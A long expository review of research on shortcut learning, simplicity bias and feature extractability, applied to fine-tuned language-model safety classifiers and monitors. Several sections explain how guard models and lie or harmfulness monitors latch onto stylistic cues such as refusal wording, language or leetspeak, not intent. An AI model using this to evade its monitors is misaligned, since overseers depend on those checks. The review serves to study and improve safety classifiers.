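In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images that mixed the cues, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another. With three classes, a network that used only colour would match the class indicated by colour every time and the class indicated by any other cue a third of the time.

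A plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour. The convolutional network also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers left colour out of the predictive cues, reliance shifted to size.

To estimate how long a description each cue needs, they looked for the smallest version of the convolutional network that could memorise that cue's labels with less than 1% error. It needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This ranking matches the order in which the networks preferred the cues. With only four cues, however, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in 24. The estimate also depends on the architecture, so it may measure what is easy for that kind of network rather than simplicity in general.

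The proposed explanation is that simple solutions are more common. If someone picks a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function f has an approximate upper limit:

p(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

K(f) is the description length of the function f, and a and b are constants, with a greater than zero. Each extra bit lowers the limit by the same factor, so functions with long descriptions are rare and training is less likely to find one. To test this, Scimeca and colleagues disturbed the weights of networks that relied on a known cue and trained them again. As expected, reliance on colour survived the largest disturbances and reliance on orientation only the smallest. But reliance on shape survived larger disturbances than reliance on size, which reverses the order of preference for those two cues.

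On a set of face photos, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on ordinary test photos, so they were probably also using an unlabelled cue.

### Reliability against availability

Hermann and colleagues varied how easily a network could extract a feature while keeping the feature's boundary the same. Each example had two underlying values, a core feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that agreed no more often. They multiplied each value by its own scale factor and spread both over 100 input numbers. Each feature needed one boundary piece and one direction, so the two did not differ on either count.

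Since neither feature was perfectly reliable, even an ideal classifier could make some use of the shortcut. The team therefore defined *shortcut bias* as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. When the two features were equally reliable, networks favoured the one with the larger scale. They favoured even a less reliable feature when its scale was much larger. In one set of tests, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature, deeper networks had more shortcut bias. Linear models had little shortcut bias, but a single hidden layer was enough to produce it.

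A theoretical analysis of very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer gives a rule for which feature wins. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero before scaling. In the team's data, a reliability of 90% corresponds to a μ of about 1.28 and 85% to about 1.04. The less reliable feature should therefore win once its scale is more than 1.24 times as large. The rule gives only the direction of the effect, however, and the analysis relies on several approximations. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the team's measure of sensitivity, so it could be tiny near the threshold. In a linear network, the difference is exactly zero.

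Networks trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photos also relied on the background more than its reliability justified. When the background conflicted with the bird, they did better if the researchers removed colour from the background, covered parts of it or made the bird larger.

### When a longer rule becomes worth learning

A network might use a shortcut because it has too little data to justify anything more complicated. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, developed this idea into a quantitative account. Imagine sending the labels of N prompts to someone who has the prompts but not the labels. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels and then send only the information needed to correct its mistakes. The expected cost is

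total bits = (bits to describe the rule) + N × (average bits per label, given the rule)

The account predicts that a network learns the rule with the lowest total. If a rule is wrong on a share e of examples, each label costs

H(e) = e · log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) · log₂(1/(1 − e)) bits.

Suppose that a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and is wrong on 10% of examples, so that each label costs 0.469 bits. The full rule takes 500 bits and is never wrong. With 100 examples, the shortcut costs about 67 bits in total and the full rule 500. With 10,000 examples, the shortcut costs about 4,710 bits and the full rule still costs 500. They cost the same when

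20 + 0.469 × N = 500

which gives an N of about 1,020. The switch comes later if the shortcut is more reliable:

| Examples on which the shortcut is right | Bits per label | Examples needed before the full rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 | about 1,020 |
| 95% | 0.286 | about 1,680 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 5,940 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 42,000 |
| 100% | 0 | the switch never comes |

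In the last row, the shortcut has no mistakes to correct, so its total stays at 20 bits however many examples there are.

Wrong labels also delay the switch to the full rule. If 8% of the labels are wrong, as may be the case in WildGuard's training data, encoding them takes about 0.402 bits per label even with the full rule. A shortcut that matches 90% of those labels then takes fewer total bits until there are about 7,200 examples, and one that matches 95% takes fewer however many examples there are.

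Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above five. One spurious feature, colour, was simple. Another was a watermark, a pattern of pixels in the image's right-hand column. The watermark covered little of the image but took many bits to describe, because a network had to memorise a bank of patterns to use it. The researchers varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns. For each setting, they compared the training set size at which the theory predicted a network would switch features with the size at which it did. The correlation was 0.976, although real networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

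The experiment measured a rule's description length by training networks on data in which only that rule's feature was informative, then adding up the extra loss before the networks learned it. A "short" rule is therefore one that a network learns from few examples. The results show that the speed at which networks learn each feature alone predicts which one they use when both are present, but not that description length in the abstract controls the outcome.

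Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a 95% reliable feature despite having enough data to learn a more complex, perfectly reliable one. This need not contradict the account. If a network needs n examples to learn the complex feature alone, learning it takes at most about n bits, because encoding each label takes one bit when the network can only guess between two. Using the complex feature instead of the 95% reliable one then saves 0.286 bits per label, so the network might need up to 3.5 times as many examples before it switches. Shah and colleagues do not report testing whether more data would have changed the result.

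More data can also increase reliance on a spurious feature. In the watermark experiments, networks relied on the digit's shape when the training set was moderately sized, but switched to the watermark as the training set grew. The watermark predicted the training labels better than the shape did, and with enough examples it became worth memorising.

### What can change the bias

Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity bias with several activation functions and optimisers, but later work suggests that the choice of either can affect the bias. An activation function determines how a unit responds to its input. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier evidence that ReLU, a common activation function, is a major source of the bias. Teney, Jiang and colleagues trained the activation function itself to improve accuracy on new data. For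 ordinary image classification, the learned function was close to a smooth version of ReLU, and accuracy hardly improved. For tables of data and for predicting numerical values, the learned functions helped networks fit more complex patterns and perform better. On data with shortcuts, different learned functions led networks to use different image features.

The optimiser is the procedure that turns errors into changes in the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer optimiser used for large language models. SGD tends to learn the strongest feature first. Muon evens out the size of its updates across directions, so it learns strong and weak features at about the same time.

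In one experiment, researchers added a single pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, and the pixel's position revealed the correct label. When the pixel and the digit indicated different labels, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, and the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon instead did better than SGD at recognising digits without the pixel. A single pixel is simple to describe and easy to separate with a cut, but when it was faint, SGD learned the more complicated digit first. This result fits the findings on availability better than it fits a ranking of features by description length.

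### Predictions for a safety classifier

A safety classifier usually starts from a pretrained language model, which may already make intent easy to extract. The following predictions assume that intent is still the more complex feature.

If a cue matches the label in every training example, the classifier should follow the cue in nearly all cases where the two conflict, and more data from the same sources should not help. Refusal wording in WildGuardMix comes close to being such a cue, but inserting refusals reversed only slightly more than half of WildGuard's correct detections. Many unharmful responses in that dataset are not refusals, so WildGuard also had to learn other features.

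If the cue has exceptions, the classifier should rely on it less as the training set grows. A more reliable cue or noisier labels should delay this shift. With the invented figures of 20 and 500 bits, a classifier trained on the 1,000 prompts in the "step by step" example would still use the phrase, because the switch comes at about 1,680 prompts. The real figures for a guard model are unknown, so the account predicts the direction of the effect but not the training set size at which the switch would happen.

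Removing one cue should shift reliance to the next simplest, as it did from colour to size. A developer who balances question words across safe and harmful prompts may therefore get a classifier that uses sentence length or topic instead of intent. If two cues match the labels equally often, the classifier should rely more on the one that is easier to extract. For example, it should rely more on a long system message repeated word for word than on a loose writing style. To test this, a developer could fine-tune the same model on two datasets that differ only in which of the two cues they contain.

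The work on availability predicts that a linear probe will rely less on a feature just because its values are large than a small network with a hidden layer will, when both are trained on the same activations. The linear probe should still use a cue that reliably predicts the label, as Fomin's linear probes probably did when they flagged unfamiliar company emails.

The watermark experiments suggest that a classifier trained on a very large set of prompts may memorise complicated signs of which dataset each prompt came from, if those signs predict the label better than intent does. Its accuracy on ordinary held-out prompts would then rise with more data, while its accuracy in a leave-one-dataset-out test would fall.

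## Does pretraining change which features are easy to learn?

A network trained from scratch has to compute every feature from raw input, which favours features that are simple to compute. A pretrained language model's activations carry information about grammar, topic and tone before fine-tuning begins, so an abstract feature like harmful intent might be about as easy for it to use as the presence of the word "kill".

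Hermann and colleagues describe an earlier finding that, when two image features predicted the label equally well, networks typically favoured the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. If fine-tuning works the same way, the feature a classifier relies on depends on what is easy to read from the pretrained model. Fine-tuning itself does not pick out the intended feature, because its updates cannot separate what makes a task learnable from what merely correlates with it (*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

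### Extractability and evidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha et al., 2021) starts from an apparent contradiction. Probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. But after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. It did so even though 10% of the training examples with word overlap had a different label.

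They proposed that extractability and the *evidence* against the spurious feature together predict which feature a fine-tuned model uses. The evidence is the share of training examples that have the spurious feature but not the intended one. In the invented "step by step" training set, 25 harmless prompts contain the phrase, so the evidence is 2.5%.

To measure extractability, the researchers labelled a dataset by one feature alone and calculated the cost in bits of sending those labels, as in Marty and colleagues' account. The sender transmits a first block of labels at one bit each, trains a classifier on them, uses its predictions to encode the next block more cheaply, and then retrains on everything sent so far:

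description length = n₁ + n₂ × L₁ + n₃ × L₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and L₁ is the average loss, in bits per label, when a classifier trained on that block predicts the next one. An invented example with 1,000 prompts compares a word with intent:

| Labels in block | Loss per label, word | Bits, word | Loss per label, intent | Bits, intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
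| 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 600 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.2 | 120 |
| **Total** | | **136** | | **430** |

The classifier eventually learns both features, but it learns the word from far fewer examples. Lovering and colleagues divide the spurious feature's description length by the intended feature's, which gives 0.32 here. A ratio above 1 would mean the intended feature is easier to learn.

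They first tried this on a small network trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, evidence in 0.1% of the examples was enough for the network to ignore the 2 completely. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers match, which has a description length over a thousand times greater, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples provided such evidence.

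For pretrained models, they generated 20 datasets that each paired a grammatical rule with a cue. In one, the rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the cue was that the noun just before the verb is singular. They then looked for the least evidence with which a fine-tuned model got nearly everything right. The table gives the rank correlation between that amount and each of three measures of description length. T5 and GPT-2 are early language models from Google and OpenAI, and the last row shows an older kind of network in which only the word vectors are pretrained.

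| Model | Intended feature alone | Spurious feature alone | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| Word vectors only | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |

The ratio predicts how much evidence is needed for every model, but for RoBERTa and GPT-2, the spurious feature's description length alone predicts it almost as well. This may be because the 20 datasets covered only three kinds of grammatical rule, so the intended features could vary less than the spurious ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an easy spurious feature is hard to train away than that an easy intended feature protects a model from relying on a spurious one.

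Still, models used the intended feature when it was the easier one, even if the cue matched the label in every training example. Shah and colleagues' small networks ignored the complex features completely in that situation. A classifier should therefore rely on a cue that is never wrong in training only if the cue is also easier to extract than intent.

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to choose one feature over another. They suggest training a model on another task that makes a feature more extractable, then checking whether the model's choice changes.

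### How much pretraining it takes

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, varied the amount of pretraining data. They trained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which they estimated was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

The researchers fine-tuned every model on 20 ambiguous tasks, each pairing a grammatical feature with a surface one. In one task, all the positive training sentences had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a", while the negative sentences had neither property, so either rule fit the training data perfectly. The test sentences were conflict cases, where the two rules give different labels. In further runs, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with conflict cases labelled by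 the grammatical rule.

| Pretraining text | Conflict cases needed before the grammatical rule overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | More than 1%, if it happens at all |
| 10 million and 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | Close to the switch with none |

When the data were fully ambiguous, only RoBERTa-base showed a grammatical preference with any regularity, and even it often used the surface rule. The preference appeared somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining text. That gap is wide, and RoBERTa-base also trained on news and web pages, while the other models had only Wikipedia and self-published books. The trend among the smaller models is better evidence for the effect of quantity, although their sizes differed too.

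The models needed much less pretraining to detect most of the grammatical features than to prefer them. When fine-tuned on one feature at a time, even models pretrained on 1 million words usually did well, though two of the four grammatical features needed about 100 million. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that most of the pretraining goes into learning which features matter. Extractability could also explain the result, because further pretraining may have kept lowering the description length of grammatical features after the models could pass these tests. Passing shows that a model can learn a feature from thousands of clear examples, not that it learns the feature as quickly as a surface cue.

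The models relied on some surface features much more than others. RoBERTa-base usually did not use the presence of "the", even when the word predicted every training label, but it relied on title case much more than on grammar. Most of the models made little use of sentence length, although a rule about length is very simple to state. The simplicity of a rule's wording was therefore a poor predictor of whether these models would adopt it.

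Harmful intent is harder to learn than the form of a verb because recognising it takes a combination of grammar, meaning and world knowledge. Warstadt and colleagues expect features that combine these to need more pretraining, and they note that RoBERTa-base is still misled by word overlap when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Later work also generally links more pretraining to less reliance on spurious features. *Think Twice* (2023) found that question-answering models with more parameters and more pretraining data mostly relied less on biased features, with exceptions that included a large RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava found that RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, relied on fewer surface patterns, but word overlap still affected both models. Editing out the overlap lowered the predicted probability that one sentence follows from the other by 11 to 15 percentage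 points on average.

### Why predicting hidden words might help

BERT and RoBERTa learn by masked language modelling, in which the model predicts hidden words from the rest of the text. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) offers a theory of why this makes a model less dependent on spurious words.

Suppose that 80% of hateful posts and 20% of harmless ones contain an identity term, and that the rest of the post determines whether it is hateful. A classifier that looks only for the term is right 80% of the time. A model that has learned to predict hidden words can instead use the surrounding words to estimate how likely an identity term is. This estimate, which Chiang calls Π, is 0.8 for every hateful post and 0.2 for every harmless one. It is as simple to use as the term itself, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies every post correctly.

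Chiang proves that if the estimate is exact and the context fully determines the label, then

I(Π; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y)

where X₁ is the spurious word, Y is the label, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. He also shows that a linear classifier can learn from Π about as quickly as from the word itself. He does not prove that a neural network will use Π, and in ordinary fine-tuning the model sees the spurious word too.

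In a toy experiment, Chiang gave networks a cue that matched the label 96% of the time and a 500-valued feature that always determined it. Without pretraining, the networks stayed at 96% accuracy for a while, and a two-layer network took 1,953 training steps on average to reach 100%. When Chiang first trained that network's lower layer to predict the cue from the 500-valued feature, it took 857 steps. Pretraining made no clear difference when the cue was uninformative. These results concern learning speed, because Chiang measured how long each network took to reach 100% accuracy.

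Chiang tested hate speech classifiers on tweets that mention minority groups. He built the training data so that every hateful example contained an identity term.

| Pretraining | Harmless tweets flagged | Accuracy on tweets naming minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 74.8% |
| Random words hidden | 25.1% | 75.8% |
| As above, but a few random words never hidden | 25.7% | 75.8% |
| As above, but identity terms never hidden | 32.5% | 73.7% |

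Comparing the last two rows tests the theory directly, because they differ only in which words stayed visible. Hiding identity terms lowered the false positive rate by about 7 points and raised accuracy by 2. Most of the drop in the false positive rate from 46.3% came from pretraining in general, which the theory does not cover. Accuracy hardly rose with that larger drop, so the pretrained classifiers almost certainly also missed more hateful tweets.

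The theory also applies only to correlations that appear in the pretraining data. Chiang pretrained on the task's own training texts, so the model could learn how identity terms correlated with context in that dataset. General pretraining gives a model no chance to learn an accidental correlation in a safety dataset, such as the one in VLGuard between unsafe queries and the opening word "Share". Most current language models also predict each word from the words before it, so they have no context from which to predict an opening word.

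### Does the training method matter?

Developers of chat models often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's responses instead of showing it correct ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test of Lovering and colleagues with reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had the intended feature and negatively if it did not. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

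When the training data contained no evidence against the spurious feature, GPT-2 earned more reward on conflict cases if the intended feature was easier to extract. When the intended feature was harder to extract, the model also needed more evidence before it stopped responding to the spurious feature alone. This evidence had to make up 1% of the training prompts for an easy feature, 5% for the rating, and 50% for a feature based on counting spaces.

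More evidence helped less on prompts that had the intended feature without the cue, a combination that never appeared in training, and the benefit was clear only in the rating task. In the space-counting task, large amounts of evidence also lowered the reward on prompts that had both features, apparently because the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. A refusing model could fail similarly if its training contained so many harmless prompts with a cue that it stopped refusing the harmful ones. The study covered few tasks and left out runs in which training had failed, so it supports the role of extractability more firmly than any particular threshold.

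*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferences, but did not measure extractability. Models often did worse when the spurious correlation affected 90% of the data instead of 10%, and no method was best on every task.

It may also matter how much of the pretrained network is updated. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) adapted pretrained image models in three ways: fitting a linear probe, fine-tuning every parameter, and fitting a probe before fine-tuning from there. With sketches as the training data, full fine-tuning reached 76% accuracy on new sketches and 45% on pictures in other styles. The linear probe reached 89% and 80%, and the combined method did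 about as well as the probe.

Full fine-tuning fit the training sketches closely, so Trivedi and colleagues suspect that it found a shortcut. Fine-tuning can also damage pretrained features that the training data don't use, which would lower accuracy on other styles even if the model had learned no shortcut. On another dataset, full fine-tuning did better than the probe on ordinary test images and images from new sources. To study simplicity bias directly, the team paired handwritten digits with photos, much as Shah and colleagues had done, and found that the existing methods were susceptible to it even with a pretrained network.

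More recent evidence from language models suggests that a feature's extractability depends on how the classifier reads it and from which token positions. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a study done partly with an automated research tool from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that how far a feature shifts a base model's average activations predicts a probe's choice of feature well, but a fine-tuned model's choice less well. Shifts at the token just before the model answers predicted the fine-tuned model's choice better.

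### Prediction or description?

Whether simplicity bias still holds once extractability is considered depends on what "simple" means, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that researchers still have no agreed definition. If it describes the text, as when a rule is short to state or a boundary has few pieces, then extractability replaces simplicity as the explanation. Such measures would not lead us to expect that RoBERTa-base would use grammar instead of a perfectly predictive "the", as it did. If "simple" means easy for a given network to learn from its starting point, the two ideas are nearly the same, and small networks are the special case in which the starting point is random. Simplicity bias in this second sense still holds after pretraining, but applying it to a particular cue requires measuring how easy that cue is to learn.

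Developers can make that measurement before they train the classifier, so extractability can in principle predict which feature the classifier will use. But the prediction is not fully independent of fine-tuning, because Lovering and colleagues let every parameter change when they calculated description length. Each measurement was therefore itself a series of small fine-tuning runs. Like the results of Marty and colleagues for small networks, theirs only link the feature a model uses to how fast it learns each feature alone.

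Measuring how easily a feature can be extracted after fine-tuning is not a substitute for measuring it beforehand. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) recounts a finding by Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) that a spurious feature was easier to extract from models trained on balanced data, where it no longer predicted the label. In the paper's own synthetic experiment, spurious features that a model needs in combination with others stayed just as extractable when they had no correlation with the label. A guard similarly needs to detect "bomb" to tell a bath bomb from an explosive, so finding the word in its activations with a probe is not evidence that the guard misuses it.

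A developer cannot get the prediction from the dataset alone either. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets* (2024) proposes a measure that needs no training, but it predicts which features an optimal classifier would favor, and a particular pretrained model may favor others. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that extractability does not carry over easily to examples placed in a prompt. It therefore remains unclear why refusal statements in a prompt raised over-refusal in Kim and Kim's experiment, where no parameters changed.

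The practical obstacle to measuring extractability for a safety classifier is the data this requires. Lovering and colleagues measured the intended feature's description length in pretrained models by training a classifier to separate texts with both the intended and spurious features from texts with only the spurious one. For a safety classifier, these texts would be harmful and harmless prompts that contain the same cue. Developers can't collect such prompts for a cue they haven't thought of, and if they have enough to measure extractability, they could also add them to the training set.

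## Can we predict which cue a fine-tuned language model will follow?

Measuring extractability separately for every suspected cue takes a lot of data. A general ranking of features would let a developer look up whether a classifier is likely to rely more on, say, formal tone or harmful content when the two occur together in the training data. The 2026 feature-strength study mentioned in the previous section produced such a ranking from hundreds of pairwise comparisons.

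### Contests between two perfect predictors

In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on Spanish passages with source code, labelled X, and English passages without it, labelled Y. Language and the presence of code each predicted every training label, so the classifier could fit the data equally well using either. The researchers then tested it on the two combinations it had not seen, Spanish without code and English with code.

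| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | Training, label X | Conflict case |
| **English** | Conflict case | Training, label Y |

The fine-tuned classifier labelled the conflict cases by language.

The study covers 37 features, each with two values. Some concern style, such as formal or casual wording, and some concern structure, such as telling a story or explaining a topic. Others concern content, including whether a passage makes false claims, gives harmful advice or flatters a user by agreeing with a mistake. Nine are mechanical marks, such as all capitals, a planted word ("walnut") or a random string. The researchers could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs, and they trained on each pair in both orientations, for a total of 1,326 contests. For language and code, the second orientation is English code against Spanish prose.

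Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages to have specified values of both features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the values. Both classes drew on the same list of topics, so topic could not reveal the label. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small pretrained model, which had to answer X or Y. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model in one version, and in another they left it unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations, averaged over all the passage's tokens.

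### One number per feature

The researchers scored a contest between features A and B by calculating the classifier's log-odds for the label A indicates over the label B indicates, then averaging them over the two kinds of conflict case. For example, if a classifier follows language with a probability of 99% on Spanish prose and 90% on English code, the log-odds are ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.6 and ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.2, so the score is their average, 3.4, in favour of language. A negative score would mean that the classifier followed code.

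They then fitted a number s, the feature strength, to each feature so that

score(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

This works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. If language had a strength of 8, code 5 and mood 1, language should beat code by 3 and mood by 7, and code should beat mood by 4. Only the differences matter, because adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change any prediction.

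The researchers tested the ratings by leaving out one pair at a time, refitting the strengths on the rest and predicting the missing result. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs in fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time in fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes, compared with the 50% expected if each result were random.

Simple differences between the passages don't seem to explain the results. Length predicted the winner 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout 50%. A predictor that only counted words was right about 67% of the time, which the researchers attribute to features such as language and code, whose two values naturally have different vocabularies.

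However, the accuracy figures apply only to features that already have ratings from other pairs. Each feature took part in up to 36 pairs, so when one pair is left out, the ratings of both features are still based on about 35 others. A developer would have to run several contests to rate a new cue, and each contest needs conflict cases for testing. The ratings show that the outcomes follow a consistent order, but not why a feature ranks high or low.

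### Safety-relevant features rank near the bottom

Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, and the language of the text were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (flattering agreement) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A monitor trained to detect lies would therefore probably learn almost any stylistic feature that was perfectly correlated with lying in its training data.

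The weaker features may have lost because the passages expressed them too faintly. The researchers tested this by exaggerating the losing feature. In one passage about ocean tides, every sentence is false, including a claim that an emperor installed underground engines to produce the tides. The classifier was fine-tuned on data in which false passages were emotional and truthful ones were flat, and it still labelled this false passage by its flat tone, with log-odds of 5.6.

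Across all pairs, exaggeration moved the probe's log-odds towards the losing feature by only 0.22 on average and changed the winner in one of 663 contests. It moved the fine-tuned model's log-odds by 3.7, which reversed 58% of the close contests but not the decisive ones. Faint expression can therefore explain some narrow losses in fine-tuning, but not lying's low overall rank.

The result for harmfulness applies only indirectly to guard models. In this study, a harmful passage is one whose advice would hurt a person who followed it, which resembles what a guard model is meant to detect in a chat model's response. Harmful intent in a user's request was not among the 37 features. The ranking also comes from a very small model, and harmfulness did better in a larger one.

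### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

For probes, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Suppose that each feature shifts a passage's average activations by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. Call the difference between passages with and without feature A u, and the corresponding difference for feature B v. If m is the average over all passages, then the four kinds of passage lie at

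- both features: m + u/2 + v/2
- neither feature: m − u/2 − v/2
- A only: m + u/2 − v/2
- B only: m − u/2 + v/2

The training data contain only passages with both features or neither. The difference between these two classes is u + v, and a strongly regularised probe, one with a heavy penalty on large weights, gives approximately this weighting to the activations. Measured from the midpoint m, its score for a passage with A only is

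(u + v) · (u − v) / 2 = (|u|² − |v|²) / 2

The products of u and v cancel, leaving only the squared lengths. If u has length 3 and v has length 2, the score is (9 − 4) / 2 = 2.5. It is positive, so the probe gives the passage the label that goes with A. A passage with only B scores −2.5, so the probe follows A there too. The result is the same whether the two directions are at right angles or partly overlap.

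This also explains why one number per feature is enough, since each feature contributes its own squared length and the margin is the difference between the two. The probes' fitted strengths closely matched the measured activation differences, even for odd features such as all capitals and the random string. The match is only approximate because features in real text don't combine in exactly this way.

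The calculation seems to conflict with a result from Hermann and colleagues, whose linear models had little bias towards features with large values. In their data, neither feature was perfectly reliable, so the labels determined how much weight each one should get, and a linear model could offset small values with larger weights. When both features are perfectly reliable, the labels don't determine how to divide the weight between them. A penalty on large weights then favours the feature with the larger difference, because that feature produces the same score with smaller weights. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, also find that a linear regression's reliance on a spurious feature depends on this penalty's strength and on how the input values vary together. A developer might therefore change which cue a probe uses by changing the penalty,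 though the feature-strength study doesn't report testing this.

*SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes an older case that fits the same pattern. Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on averaged activations to predict a person's profession from text, using data in which gender matched profession perfectly. On balanced data, the probe was 63% accurate, compared with 93% for one trained without the correlation. If it was right in nearly all the cases where gender and profession agreed, it must have been right in only about a quarter of those where they conflicted.

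### Why the calculation fails for fine-tuning

Activation differences over the whole passage are much worse at predicting the fine-tuned model's choices. Their rank correlation with the fine-tuning strengths was 0.63, where 1 would mean that both rank the cues in the same order. Many planted marks were far stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the activations suggested.

Averaging probably accounts for much of the gap. Suppose that Spanish shifts each of a passage's 100 tokens by 3 units, and that a planted "walnut" shifts two tokens by 30 units and no others. The average shift is 3 for Spanish and 0.6 for "walnut". By the calculation above, their strengths in a probe are proportional to 9 and 0.36, so "walnut" has little effect on the probe. A fine-tuned model produces its answer at the final token instead of averaging over tokens, and training can teach it to search the passage for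 the one word that determines the label. The researchers suggest a similar explanation but did not confirm it.

The rank correlation with the fine-tuning strengths rose to 0.85 when they measured activation differences in the unchanged model at the final token of the prompt. Much of what determines which cue the fine-tuned model will follow is therefore present before fine-tuning, but a probe on averaged activations detects it poorly. Paduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, report that spurious features they found with linear probes persisted after full fine-tuning. This is compatible with the feature-strength results, since a cue can influence both a linear probe and a fine-tuned classifier without having the same rank in each.

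### What fits simplicity bias and what does not

The broad pattern fits simplicity bias. When two features predict the labels equally well, the classifier usually follows one of them, and a feature it prefers in one pairing is usually preferred in many others. It follows features visible in almost every word, such as language, over features that require knowledge of the world, such as whether a claim is true. Differences in reliability can't explain this preference, because every feature predicted the correct label for every training example.

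However, the researchers never measured simplicity separately from the outcomes. A high rating means a feature tends to win, so explaining the wins by the rating would be circular. Three of their results are also hard to reconcile with a single ranking from simple to complex.

The planted strings are the clearest example. "The passage contains 'walnut'" is about as short as a rule can be, and it is the same rule for both kinds of classifier, yet the cue is strong only in fine-tuning. So how simply a person can state a rule can't determine which cue a classifier follows. How easily a particular classifier learns the rule might, but then each kind of classifier needs its own ranking of cues. Even for probes, the ranking depends on which layer they read. Language is strong in the early layers, drops sharply in the middle, and is strongest near the end. Argumentative structure rises almost to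 the top in the middle layers.

Reversing a correlation can also change which feature the model learns. The model learned mood when trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones. The four kinds of passage and the simplicity of each feature are the same in both cases, so a fixed number per feature can't explain both results. The same thing happened when sycophancy competed with hedging. The effect occurs almost only in fine-tuning, as expected from the calculation for probes, where reversing B turns v into −v and leaves its length unchanged. It was more common when the two features overlapped in the activations, but the researchers found no rule that predicted it.

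In about 40% of fine-tuning runs between features of similar strength, the model used neither feature and gave nearly every input the same label. Simplicity bias doesn't cover these runs, because it concerns the choice among features that predict the label, and here the model learned none of them. Part of the link between similar strength and this failure may come from the scoring. A model that always gives the same label agrees with one feature on one kind of conflict case and with the other feature on the other kind, so its average score is near zero and the features look equally strong. In other runs between features of similar strength, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used.

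Real safety data also contain many cues. An extension of the design used six correlated features instead of two, with one label for each. Probes and fine-tuning agreed less in that setting, so the two-way ratings may not apply to a dataset with many competing cues.

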